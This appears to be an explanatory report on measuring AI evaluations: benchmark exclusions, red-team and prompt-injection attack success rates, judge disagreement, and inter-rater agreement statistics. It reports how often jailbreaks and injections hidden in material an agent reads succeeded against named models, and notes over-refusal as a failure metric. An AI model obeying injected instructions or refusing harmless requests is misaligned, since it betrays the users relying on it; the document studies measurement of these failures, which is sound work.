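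In the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic says it marks retrieved answers on Humanity's Last Exam as wrong, but the sections on the exam don't give the number of answers affected. For ProgramBench, Anthropic reports that it excludes 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program itself scores below 0.9 on the hidden tests.

In a footnote to its announcement of Opus 4.7, which was released between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic states that its memorisation screen flagged some problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. The blogger ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that Anthropic didn't identify those problems, and argues that Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro isn't real. The published figures don't settle this. The lead is 5.7 points, or about 42 of the 731 problems. If Opus 4.7 had passed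 42 flagged problems that GPT-5.5 failed, removing them would erase the lead. The Mythos Preview screen removed at least 58 problems from the same benchmark.

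## What red-team evaluations leave out

Red-team evaluations usually have no fixed list of items, so exclusions are harder to spot than in a benchmark. Leaving out successful attacks also makes a model look safer, which benefits its developer.

### What counts as one attack

The calculation looks like any other score:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks counted

An "attack" can be one attempt, one prompt, a whole conversation, or a goal that a tester pursues over many tries. Success rates are highest when testers get many tries at a goal and need only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, that chance is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50.

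Real tries aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads:

| Tries | Success rate if tries were independent | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The shortfall at 100 tries suggests that attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios but keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. Readers therefore can't work out the 100-try rate from the one-try rate, and developers need to report both.

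Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) at least once. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, a safeguard that screens what the agent reads lowered the rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but a developer who reported only one measure could present the result as either an improvement or a setback.

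Comparing attack success rates can be meaningless when they are based on different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and effectively needed only one success, while the older method was scored on a single response. A request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which method is better.

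Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. In one configuration, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of the apparent effectiveness of these methods may come from the number of tries.

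### Filters on prompts and attempts

As with benchmark items, what an exclusion does to the rate depends on how often the excluded attempts succeed:

| What the evaluator leaves out | Likely effect on the rate |
|---|---|
| Prompts that aren't clearly harmful | Falls, because models readily answer them |
| Very blunt prompts | Rises, because models refuse most of them |
| Near-duplicates | Falls if testers repeated what worked, rises if they repeated what didn't |
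| Attempts by careless testers | Rises, because these attempts usually fail |
| Unreadable or off-topic answers | Rises, unless the judge had mistaken them for harmful ones |
| Refusals | Rises, often enormously |
| Answers on which graders disagree | Usually falls if most attacks clearly fail |
| Attacks the developer has since blocked | Falls |

Red-team prompt sets often include prompts that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. In the original study, 31–52% of the prompts "succeeded" without any attack, depending on the model. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts are harmless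 and a model answers all of them, along with eight of the 80 harmful ones. The attack success rate is 28% with the harmless prompts and 10% without them, so removing them corrects the rate. Many safety benchmarks probably need this kind of correction, given that Wang and colleagues' automated audit flagged major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks.

Other filters make the test harder for the model. *MENTOR* (2025), which tests for risks in specialist fields, removes "overly explicit" prompts as well as malformed and off-topic ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes only attacks that had worked on at least one of three other models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this selection can be unfair to models that resemble those used in the filter. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may affect models differently.

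Removing duplicates can change what a benchmark mostly measures. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) began with 17,175 prompts from four sources. Removing near-duplicates and applying simple rules left 3,133, and later checks reduced these to 1,942. One source shrank from 12,662 prompts to 1,820 in the first stage, so its share fell from 74% to 58%. Evaluators also choose how similar two prompts must be before they remove one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) drops prompts whose wording overlaps by more than 0.7 on a standard scale, while *MENTOR* sends close matches to a human reviewer.

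Excluding unreadable answers can have a large effect on a single model's results. Choi and colleagues excluded 167 of 12,150 responses (1.4%) from models built for particular countries, because of problems such as token limits and garbled text, but 100 of these came from one French model, CroissantLLM, which had 450 responses in total. Its reported attack success rate of 8.0% corresponds to 28 of the remaining 350. Across all 450, the rate could be anywhere from 6.2% to 28.4%, depending on how many of the excluded responses were successful attacks.

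In a sensitivity analysis that counted every excluded response as a successful attack, the main correlation barely changed, going from −0.81 to −0.79. This supports the general pattern across models, but CroissantLLM's own score remains uncertain.

Choi and colleagues kept readable but irrelevant or incoherent responses in the denominator and reported their share separately, which is more informative than dropping them. Of seven country-specific models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more of these responses than proper refusals, so the low rates of those four came largely from failing to engage with the request.

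### Why refusals must stay in the count

In a red-team evaluation, the request is harmful, so the developer wants the model to refuse. A refusal is a failed attack and belongs in the denominator of the attack success rate.

Suppose two models each face 1,000 attacks and each give 20 harmful answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless answers | 30 | 280 |
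| Refusals | 950 | 700 |
| Attack success rate, all attacks | 2% | 2% |
| Attack success rate without refusals | 40% | 6.7% |

Excluding refusals makes the more cautious model look six times as dangerous. Treating them as missing data is no better, because if the contents of Model A's 950 missing responses were unknown, its true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

In a safety test where refusing counts as success, an evaluator could accidentally leave the model's successes unscored, for example by using Inspect's option to treat refusals as errors.

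Excluding blank responses can also distort comparisons between models. In its own test, the security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 returned nothing 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8, although their safety scores were nearly the same. If 5% of each model's responses, including blanks, were harmful, dropping the blanks would give attack success rates of about 13% for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 4.8. Evaluators should check that a blank didn't come from a broken connection before counting it as safe.

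Refusing a harmless request is a failure, so evaluators often run a second set of prompts to measure over-refusal. On Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of benign ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure but the worst possible score, 100%, on the second.

### Ganguli's dataset and disagreement about harm

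*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic dataset of 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. The researchers kept almost everything they collected. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn, the tester saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, so a four-turn attack gave the model eight chances to produce a harmful response. Testers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

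Ganguli and colleagues kept repetitive attacks from workers who saved time by filling different words into a template. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, and 46% targeted a single model, so an overall success rate depends heavily on a few people's habits and on that model. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for very active workers and for differences in skill.

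The public version excludes conversations that seemed to contain personal data. Some attacks were attempts to obtain such data, so the filter probably removed successful attacks more often than failed ones.

Three reviewers then rated a random sample of 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale as the testers. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's rating. This suggests that testers saw their own attacks somewhat differently from other people. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) excludes testers' ratings of their own prompts for this reason.

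Clearer instructions may help raters agree. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three of the researchers discussed the labels and chose examples before rating 1,000 responses separately. Their agreement was 0.95 on alpha. Ganguli and colleagues, who used a similar measure, had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The tasks also differed, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap in agreement.

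Raters disagree more about some prompts and models than others, so dropping disputed answers could remove more of one model's results than another's. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters agreed most on prompts that were completely safe or completely harmful, and kappa was 0.55 on a set chosen to include borderline cases. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, alpha was 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. A follow-up study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), also found that agreement varied by model.

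Benchmarks also differ in how they use reviewers' votes. Choi and colleagues discarded a candidate prompt if either of two native speakers rejected it, whereas *OpenSafeIntent* removes a set of prompts only if all its annotators rate it poor.

### The same answers under different judges

Even with identical responses and no exclusions, the judge can change the result. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and one of the researchers labelled every response by hand. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was safer:

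| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many harmful answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human grader had not counted as harmful. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and were apparently flagged because of the words in the refusals. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's results differed statistically significantly between the models, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

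All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the human had labelled as successful attacks. If Wan and colleagues had dropped these 112, the attack success rate based on the human labels would have fallen from 4.6% to 1.0%.

The reported success rate also depends on the cut-off. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

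These results come from English prompts in one dataset and two older models, with human labels from a single person. Larger differences were more stable. When Wan and colleagues compared two attack methods, every judge found the same one more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A gap of that size is more trustworthy than a gap of a few points between two models.

Using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as:

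expected rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

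*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in which every apparent jailbreak success received a second, independent judgement. Rechecking only the apparent successes can only lower the measured success rate, because harmful answers that the first judge missed stay uncounted. Auditing only the benchmark tasks that a model fails is equally one-sided.

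### Attacks fixed before release

Developers run red-team tests partly to find weaknesses they can fix. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks work, the developer blocks those 20, and all 1,000 fail when rerun. The original 2% success rate is too high for the released model, but 0% is probably too low, because the fixes may not stop attacks that nobody has tried. Testing the fixed model with new attacks would give a more accurate estimate.

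Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety if the test used too few prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model fails on 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing every failure. If the model fails on one prompt in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000. At that rate, a test using AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, would find no failures about 59% of the time.

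Kaur also argues that a high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative. If an attack works on 90% of tries against both safe and unsafe models, evaluators can't use the result to tell the models apart.

### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's card for Opus 5, from July 2026, gives more detail about attempts than about exclusions or grading:

| Test | Attempts | Reported selection | How the card says success was decided |
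|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests | Number of prompts not given | None | Not stated |
| Prompt injection benchmark | Results for 1, 10 and 15 tries | 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, after removing duplicates | Not stated |
| Prompt injection in coding | 200 per scenario, 40 scenarios | None | Not stated |
| Prompt injection in a browser | 10 per scenario, 129 scenarios | Only scenarios in which the agent sees the attack | Automatic check |
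| Cyber misuse | Up to 400 calls to the model per session | None | Automatic check |

The browser filter reasonably excludes attacks the agent never sees, since they don't test its resistance. The resulting attack success rate will therefore be higher than the rate across all attempts in real use. For the prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks before selection, so readers can't tell how unusual the chosen 1,130 are.

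Outside testers' results are even harder to convert into a success rate. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours testing the safeguards against cyber misuse and completed one task, while 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts they made. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed in all 150 attempts per task, but if an attack worked 1% of the time, 150 independent attempts would all fail about 22% of the time. These tests used an earlier version of Opus 5, and Anthropic doesn't say in the card how many weaknesses it fixed before release.

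The card qualifies its comparisons between companies more carefully. On the prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate about 15 times as high. Within 15 attempts, the figures were 2.0% and 20.0%, a tenfold difference. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through public services that may have included some, which would favour its rivals. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition that had used that model as a target.

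Press coverage can obscure whether an attack success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. The 31.5% in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is the per-attempt rate for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 card gives the same per-attempt rate for that model, but also reports that at least one attack succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%.

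OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 isn't enough to determine how the two companies compare. According to VentureBeat, it covers prompt injection only for connectors, which link the model to other services, and only with attacks that OpenAI already knew about. It also reports a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% would put it on the same scale as an attack success rate, but the attacks, the setting and the number of tries would still differ.

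## How agreement between graders is calculated

The simplest measure of consistency between graders is percent agreement, the share of answers to which they give the same label. Suppose two graders each read the same 100 answers and label every one safe or harmful:

| | Grader B: safe | Grader B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Grader A: harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
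| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Their percent agreement is 92%, but graders who never read the answers could do almost as well. If each of them picked six of the 100 answers at random and labeled those harmful and the rest safe, they would still agree on about 89, because both would label most answers safe.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement coefficients try to correct for this. Most of them have the same form:

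coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. These coefficients differ mainly in how they define expected agreement, as Klein (2018) explains in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*.

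Cohen's kappa suits two graders and unordered labels. Its expected agreement is how often the graders would agree if they labelled answers independently of each other but kept their own rates of "safe" and "harmful". Here, both would say safe 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both would say harmful 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), which adds up to 88.72%:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29

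If one grader gives every answer the same label and the other doesn't, kappa is zero however often they agree. For example, if A calls every answer safe and B calls 94% of them safe, they agree on 94% of answers, but the agreement expected by chance is also 94%. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 on some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label.

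*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, one on which its raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases and one on which they agreed in all 14. That value is possible for the first attribute but not for the second, because with perfect agreement kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one label and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they used only one.

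### The same graders on a different mix of answers

Now suppose the graders agree that 46 answers are safe and 46 are harmful, and disagree on the other 8, with 4 in each direction as before. Percent agreement is still 92%. But each grader now uses each label half the time, so the expected agreement is only 50%, and kappa is 0.84.

The same two people could grade both sets equally well and still get a kappa of 0.29 on the mostly safe set and 0.84 on the balanced one. Suppose each grader is right 95.8% of the time, on safe and harmful answers alike, and their mistakes are independent. We would then expect the mostly safe set's counts of 90, 4, 4 and 2 if about two of the 100 answers are really harmful, and the balanced set's counts of 46, 4, 4 and 46 if half are.

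A "harmful" label is much less trustworthy in the mostly safe set. When one grader calls an answer harmful, the other agrees in only two of six cases in that set, compared with 46 of 50 in the balanced set. If the graders are right 95.8% of the time, about a third of their "harmful" labels are correct in the mostly safe set and about 96% in the balanced one. The mostly safe set has so few harmful answers that mislabeling even a small share of the safe ones produces most of the "harmful" labels.

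The score also depends on how the two graders' verdicts are combined. In the mostly safe set, the rate of harmful answers is 6% according to each grader alone, 2% if both have to agree, and 10% if one flag is enough. A developer could therefore report a rate five times as high by requiring one flag instead of two. In the balanced set, the same three rules give 50%, 46% and 54%.

### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over kappa

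The statistician Kilem Gwet blames the formula when kappa is low despite high percent agreement. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is −0.03.

Gwet argues that graders guess only when they are unsure, so it is wrong to calculate expected agreement as if every rating could be a guess. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, assumes that a grader knows the right label for some items and picks one of the two labels at random for the rest. Nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the graders use the two labels. If p is the average share of answers that the graders call harmful, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is highest when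 they use both labels equally. Guesses would produce agreement half the time, so expected agreement is half that estimate, or 2p(1 − p).

For the mostly safe set, that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 11.28%, far below the 88.72% used for kappa:

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) ÷ (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91

| | Mostly safe set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
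| Share of one grader's "harmful" labels that the other shares | 33% | 92% |

Vach and Gerke (2023) raise the main objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. AC1 can therefore be high even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If each grader had independently called a random 6% of the answers harmful, AC1 would be about 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 above, while kappa would be about zero. In one of their examples, two raters each say "positive" 90% of the time and disagree as much as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

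The same problem appears in Gwet's own example, where the two raters gave seven negative ratings between them but never to the same person. If they had been grading answers and "negative" meant "harmful", they would have flagged seven answers without agreeing on any, and AC1 would still be 0.94.

Gwet also shows mathematically that AC1 comes closer than kappa to the raters' true reliability when one label is rare. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising because Gwet defined true reliability using the same guessing model that produced AC1. For graders who are right 95.8% of the time, true reliability by Gwet's definition would be 0.91 in both sets. AC1 matches that value in the mostly safe set but is too low in the balanced one.

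Some researchers don't see the low kappa as a paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is well known to be hard to achieve when the subjects are very similar. According to *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, Zhao, Liu and Deng reviewed 22 agreement coefficients in 2013 and found unrealistic assumptions about raters in every one. Klaus Krippendorff, whose coefficient they criticised most, blamed their findings on "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language".

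In a safety test where harmful answers are rare, kappa is more useful than AC1 because a high AC1 doesn't show that the graders can identify the harmful ones. Percent agreement is enough to show how many verdicts would change with a different grader.

The worst option is to calculate several coefficients and report only the highest. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and also reporting the percent agreement, how common each label is, and at least one alternative calculation. With two graders and two labels, an evaluator can publish the four counts so that readers can calculate any of these coefficients themselves.

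### Ordered grades, several graders and missing ratings

Evaluations often have more than two graders or two labels, and the right coefficient depends on what the ratings look like:

| Ratings | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two graders, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two graders, ordered grades such as 0 to 3 | Weighted kappa |
| Several graders, unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of graders, with some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
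| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |
| Unordered labels, one of them very common | AC1, alongside kappa or alpha |

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit when two grades are close. On a scale from 0 to 3, ordinary kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 3. Linear weights give 0.67 of full credit to grades one step apart and 0.33 to grades two steps apart. Quadratic weights give 0.89 and 0.56.

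The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. Suppose two graders each grade the same 100 answers and use each of the four grades 25 times. They give the same grade to 60 answers and differ by one step on the other 40. Kappa is 0.47 without weights, 0.68 with linear weights and 0.84 with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights make sense if a one-step difference hardly matters, but not if the evaluator later counts every 2 or 3 as a failure, because the step from 1 to 2 then determines whether an answer fails.

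**Fleiss' kappa** measures agreement between pairs of graders. If two of three graders call an answer safe and one calls it harmful, one of the three possible pairs agrees. Suppose three graders label 100 answers, and all three call 80 safe and five harmful. Of the other 15, ten get one "harmful" label and five get two. Observed agreement is 90%, with 85% from the unanimous answers and 5% from the split ones, where a third of the pairs agree. Of the 300 labels, 35 are "harmful", so the agreement expected by chance is 79.4% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.51.

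Fleiss' kappa combines all the graders' labels into one overall rate, as Scott's pi does, so it isn't an extension of Cohen's kappa despite its name. A difference in strictness between graders lowers it slightly more than it lowers Cohen's. If one grader flags ten of 100 answers and another flags the same ten plus 20 more, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 and Fleiss' is 0.38. The advantage of Fleiss' kappa is that the evaluator doesn't need to know who gave which label, so a different set of three people can grade each answer.

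**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For the mostly safe set, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimal places, so switching to alpha doesn't reduce the effect of rare labels. Its advantage is that it can handle missing ratings and different kinds of values. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5, but seven of the 48 ratings are missing. One item is excluded because it has only one rating, which can't be compared with anything. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, so evaluators need to report which of these they assumed.

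Alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, but the result may be biased. Klein cites evidence that when ratings are missing completely at random, using the incomplete items works better than discarding them, but knows of no studies of other cases. If graders skip the answers they find hardest to grade, the remaining ratings will make them look more consistent than they are.

Some graders can give an answer several labels at once, for example by ticking every type of harm it contains. Menzner and Leidner warn that percent agreement then rises if the list includes labels nobody uses, because the graders agree that those labels don't apply. Their formulas show that unused labels also raise AC1 but don't change the version of their coefficient based on Fleiss' kappa.

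### Numerical scores

For numerical scores, evaluators usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random error. It has several forms, which can give very different results for the same scores.

Suppose grader A gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of ten, and grader B gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They rank the answers identically, but B is always two points more generous. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is a perfect 1. The intraclass correlation could be any of these:

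| Form | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, single grader | Different people grade each answer | 0.43 |
| Absolute agreement, single grader | One of these graders will score each answer, and the number itself matters | 0.56 |
| Absolute agreement, average of two | Both graders will score each answer, and the evaluator will average them | 0.71 |
| Consistency, single grader | Only the order and spacing of the answers matter | 1.00 |

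If an evaluator reports only "the ICC was 0.71", readers can't tell whether this intraclass correlation coefficient describes the reliability of a single grader's scores or of the average of two graders' scores. Readers also need to know whether the graders represent a larger pool, because if they don't, the result applies only to those graders.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use both absolute-agreement forms, ICC(A,1) for a single grader and ICC(A,k) for the average of k graders. They prefer these to the Pearson correlation because the correlation ignores differences in strictness between graders. A grader who is always two points too generous doesn't distort the comparison between models if that person grades every model, but would if each model had a different grader.

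The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, much as kappa depends on the mix of labels. If all the answers are about equally good, small differences between graders make up most of the variation, which lowers the correlation. Mixing very different tasks raises it. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" because a panel of model graders can look excellent on a combined set but much less reliable on one of its parts.

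### One grader or a panel

The average of several graders is more reliable than a single grader because their random errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one grader's reliability is 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. Each extra grader helps less than the one before, and reaching 0.9 would take nine. The formula assumes that the graders are equally good and make independent errors. If they all misread the instructions in the same way, averaging won't remove the mistake.

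Evaluators should report the reliability figure that matches how they produced the score. Often several people grade a small sample to check their agreement and then divide the remaining answers between them. Most of the score then comes from answers graded by one person, so the panel's reliability would overstate how reliable the score is.

Reliability is also hard to compare between panels of different sizes. Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.957 for a panel of 12 people and 0.944 for a panel of six models. Working backwards with the formula gives about 0.65 for one person and 0.74 for one model. The human panel was slightly more reliable because it had twice as many members.

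### How many answers to grade twice

A coefficient from a sample is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. Gwet's method, which Klein describes, gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.65 for the kappa of 0.29 in the mostly safe set, and 0.73 to 0.95 for kappa in the balanced set. Both sets have 100 answers, but kappa in the mostly safe set depends heavily on the two answers that both graders called harmful. If B had called one of those two safe, kappa would have dropped to 0.13.

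AC1's interval for the mostly safe set is much narrower, from 0.84 to 0.98, partly because the rare harmful answers hardly affect AC1. The narrower interval therefore doesn't make AC1 the better measure.

These intervals account for the choice of answers but not the choice of graders, and two other graders might agree more or less often. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that earlier methods ignored this source of variation. Klein's software can include it, but only with at least three graders. According to *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, the standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have used, is invalid for confidence intervals.

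The number of answers to grade twice depends on how rare the labels are. To estimate kappa to within about 0.1, the evaluator would need roughly 115 answers like those in the balanced set, but about 1,300 like those in the mostly safe set. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software company ATLAS.ti, gives a rule of thumb that there should be enough data to produce at least five agreements by chance on each label. If each grader calls 6% of answers harmful, they will both do so by chance on 0.36% of answers, so five such agreements would take about 1,400 answers. If each calls half of them harmful, 20 answers are enough.

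The simplest way to choose answers for measuring agreement is to sample at random from all those that count towards the score. The sample should cover every model and type of prompt, because agreement can vary between them. Choosing only clear cases would inflate the measured agreement.

When harmful answers are rare, a random sample may contain almost none. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests planning a reliability study with about equal numbers of the two kinds of cases. This makes the estimate of kappa more precise, but reporting the balanced set's kappa of 0.84 would mislead readers if only 2% of the real answers were harmful.

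A compromise is to include extra answers that are likely to be harmful and then weight the results. Suppose a model grader has flagged 500 of 10,000 answers. The evaluator could have people double-grade 200 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones, then count each flagged answer as 2.5 answers and each unflagged one as 47.5. The weighted counts would represent the full set, but a single harmful answer among the unflagged ones would have a large effect.

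The graders also have to work separately, and the evaluator should calculate agreement before they discuss their differences. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports how often its two annotators agreed before they discussed and settled all their disagreements. The sample shouldn't include answers that the graders used to practise or to write the instructions, since they have already agreed on how to label those.

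### Thresholds for acceptable agreement

By a common convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good enough to rely on, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. For kappa, many researchers use labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate |
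| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair |
| From 0 up to 0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0 | Poor |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The divisions don't account for how common each label is, so the same graders' agreement could be rated "fair" on the mostly safe set and "almost perfect" on the balanced one.

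Vach and Gerke object to applying labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for one set of ratings. An evaluator could therefore get a better label for the same ratings by reporting AC1 instead of kappa.

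Researchers also usually ignore the estimate's uncertainty when they pick a label. Klein describes Gwet's alternative of choosing the highest label that the true value reaches with at least 95% probability. By this rule, the balanced set's kappa of 0.84 is only "substantial", and the mostly safe set's 0.29 drops from "fair" to "poor".

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, call the verbal labels arbitrary and instead use experts' agreement with one another as the standard for models. This standard accounts for the task's difficulty, but it is low where the experts disagree.

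### Agreement and correctness

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. If 20 of the 90 answers that both graders called safe were really harmful, percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 would all stay the same.

Agreement limits how accurate the graders can be, but high agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. If each answer is either safe or harmful, one grader is wrong whenever they disagree. In the mostly safe set, they therefore made at least eight mistakes in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 96%. If they were also wrong on all 92 answers on which they agreed, their average accuracy would be 4%.

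Graders are most likely to make the same mistakes when they have the same training or the same gaps in knowledge. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* that people who share limitations can agree closely without producing a valid analysis. Two graders with no chemistry training might both miss a dangerous synthesis route, and a model that grades the same answer twice is likely to repeat its mistakes.

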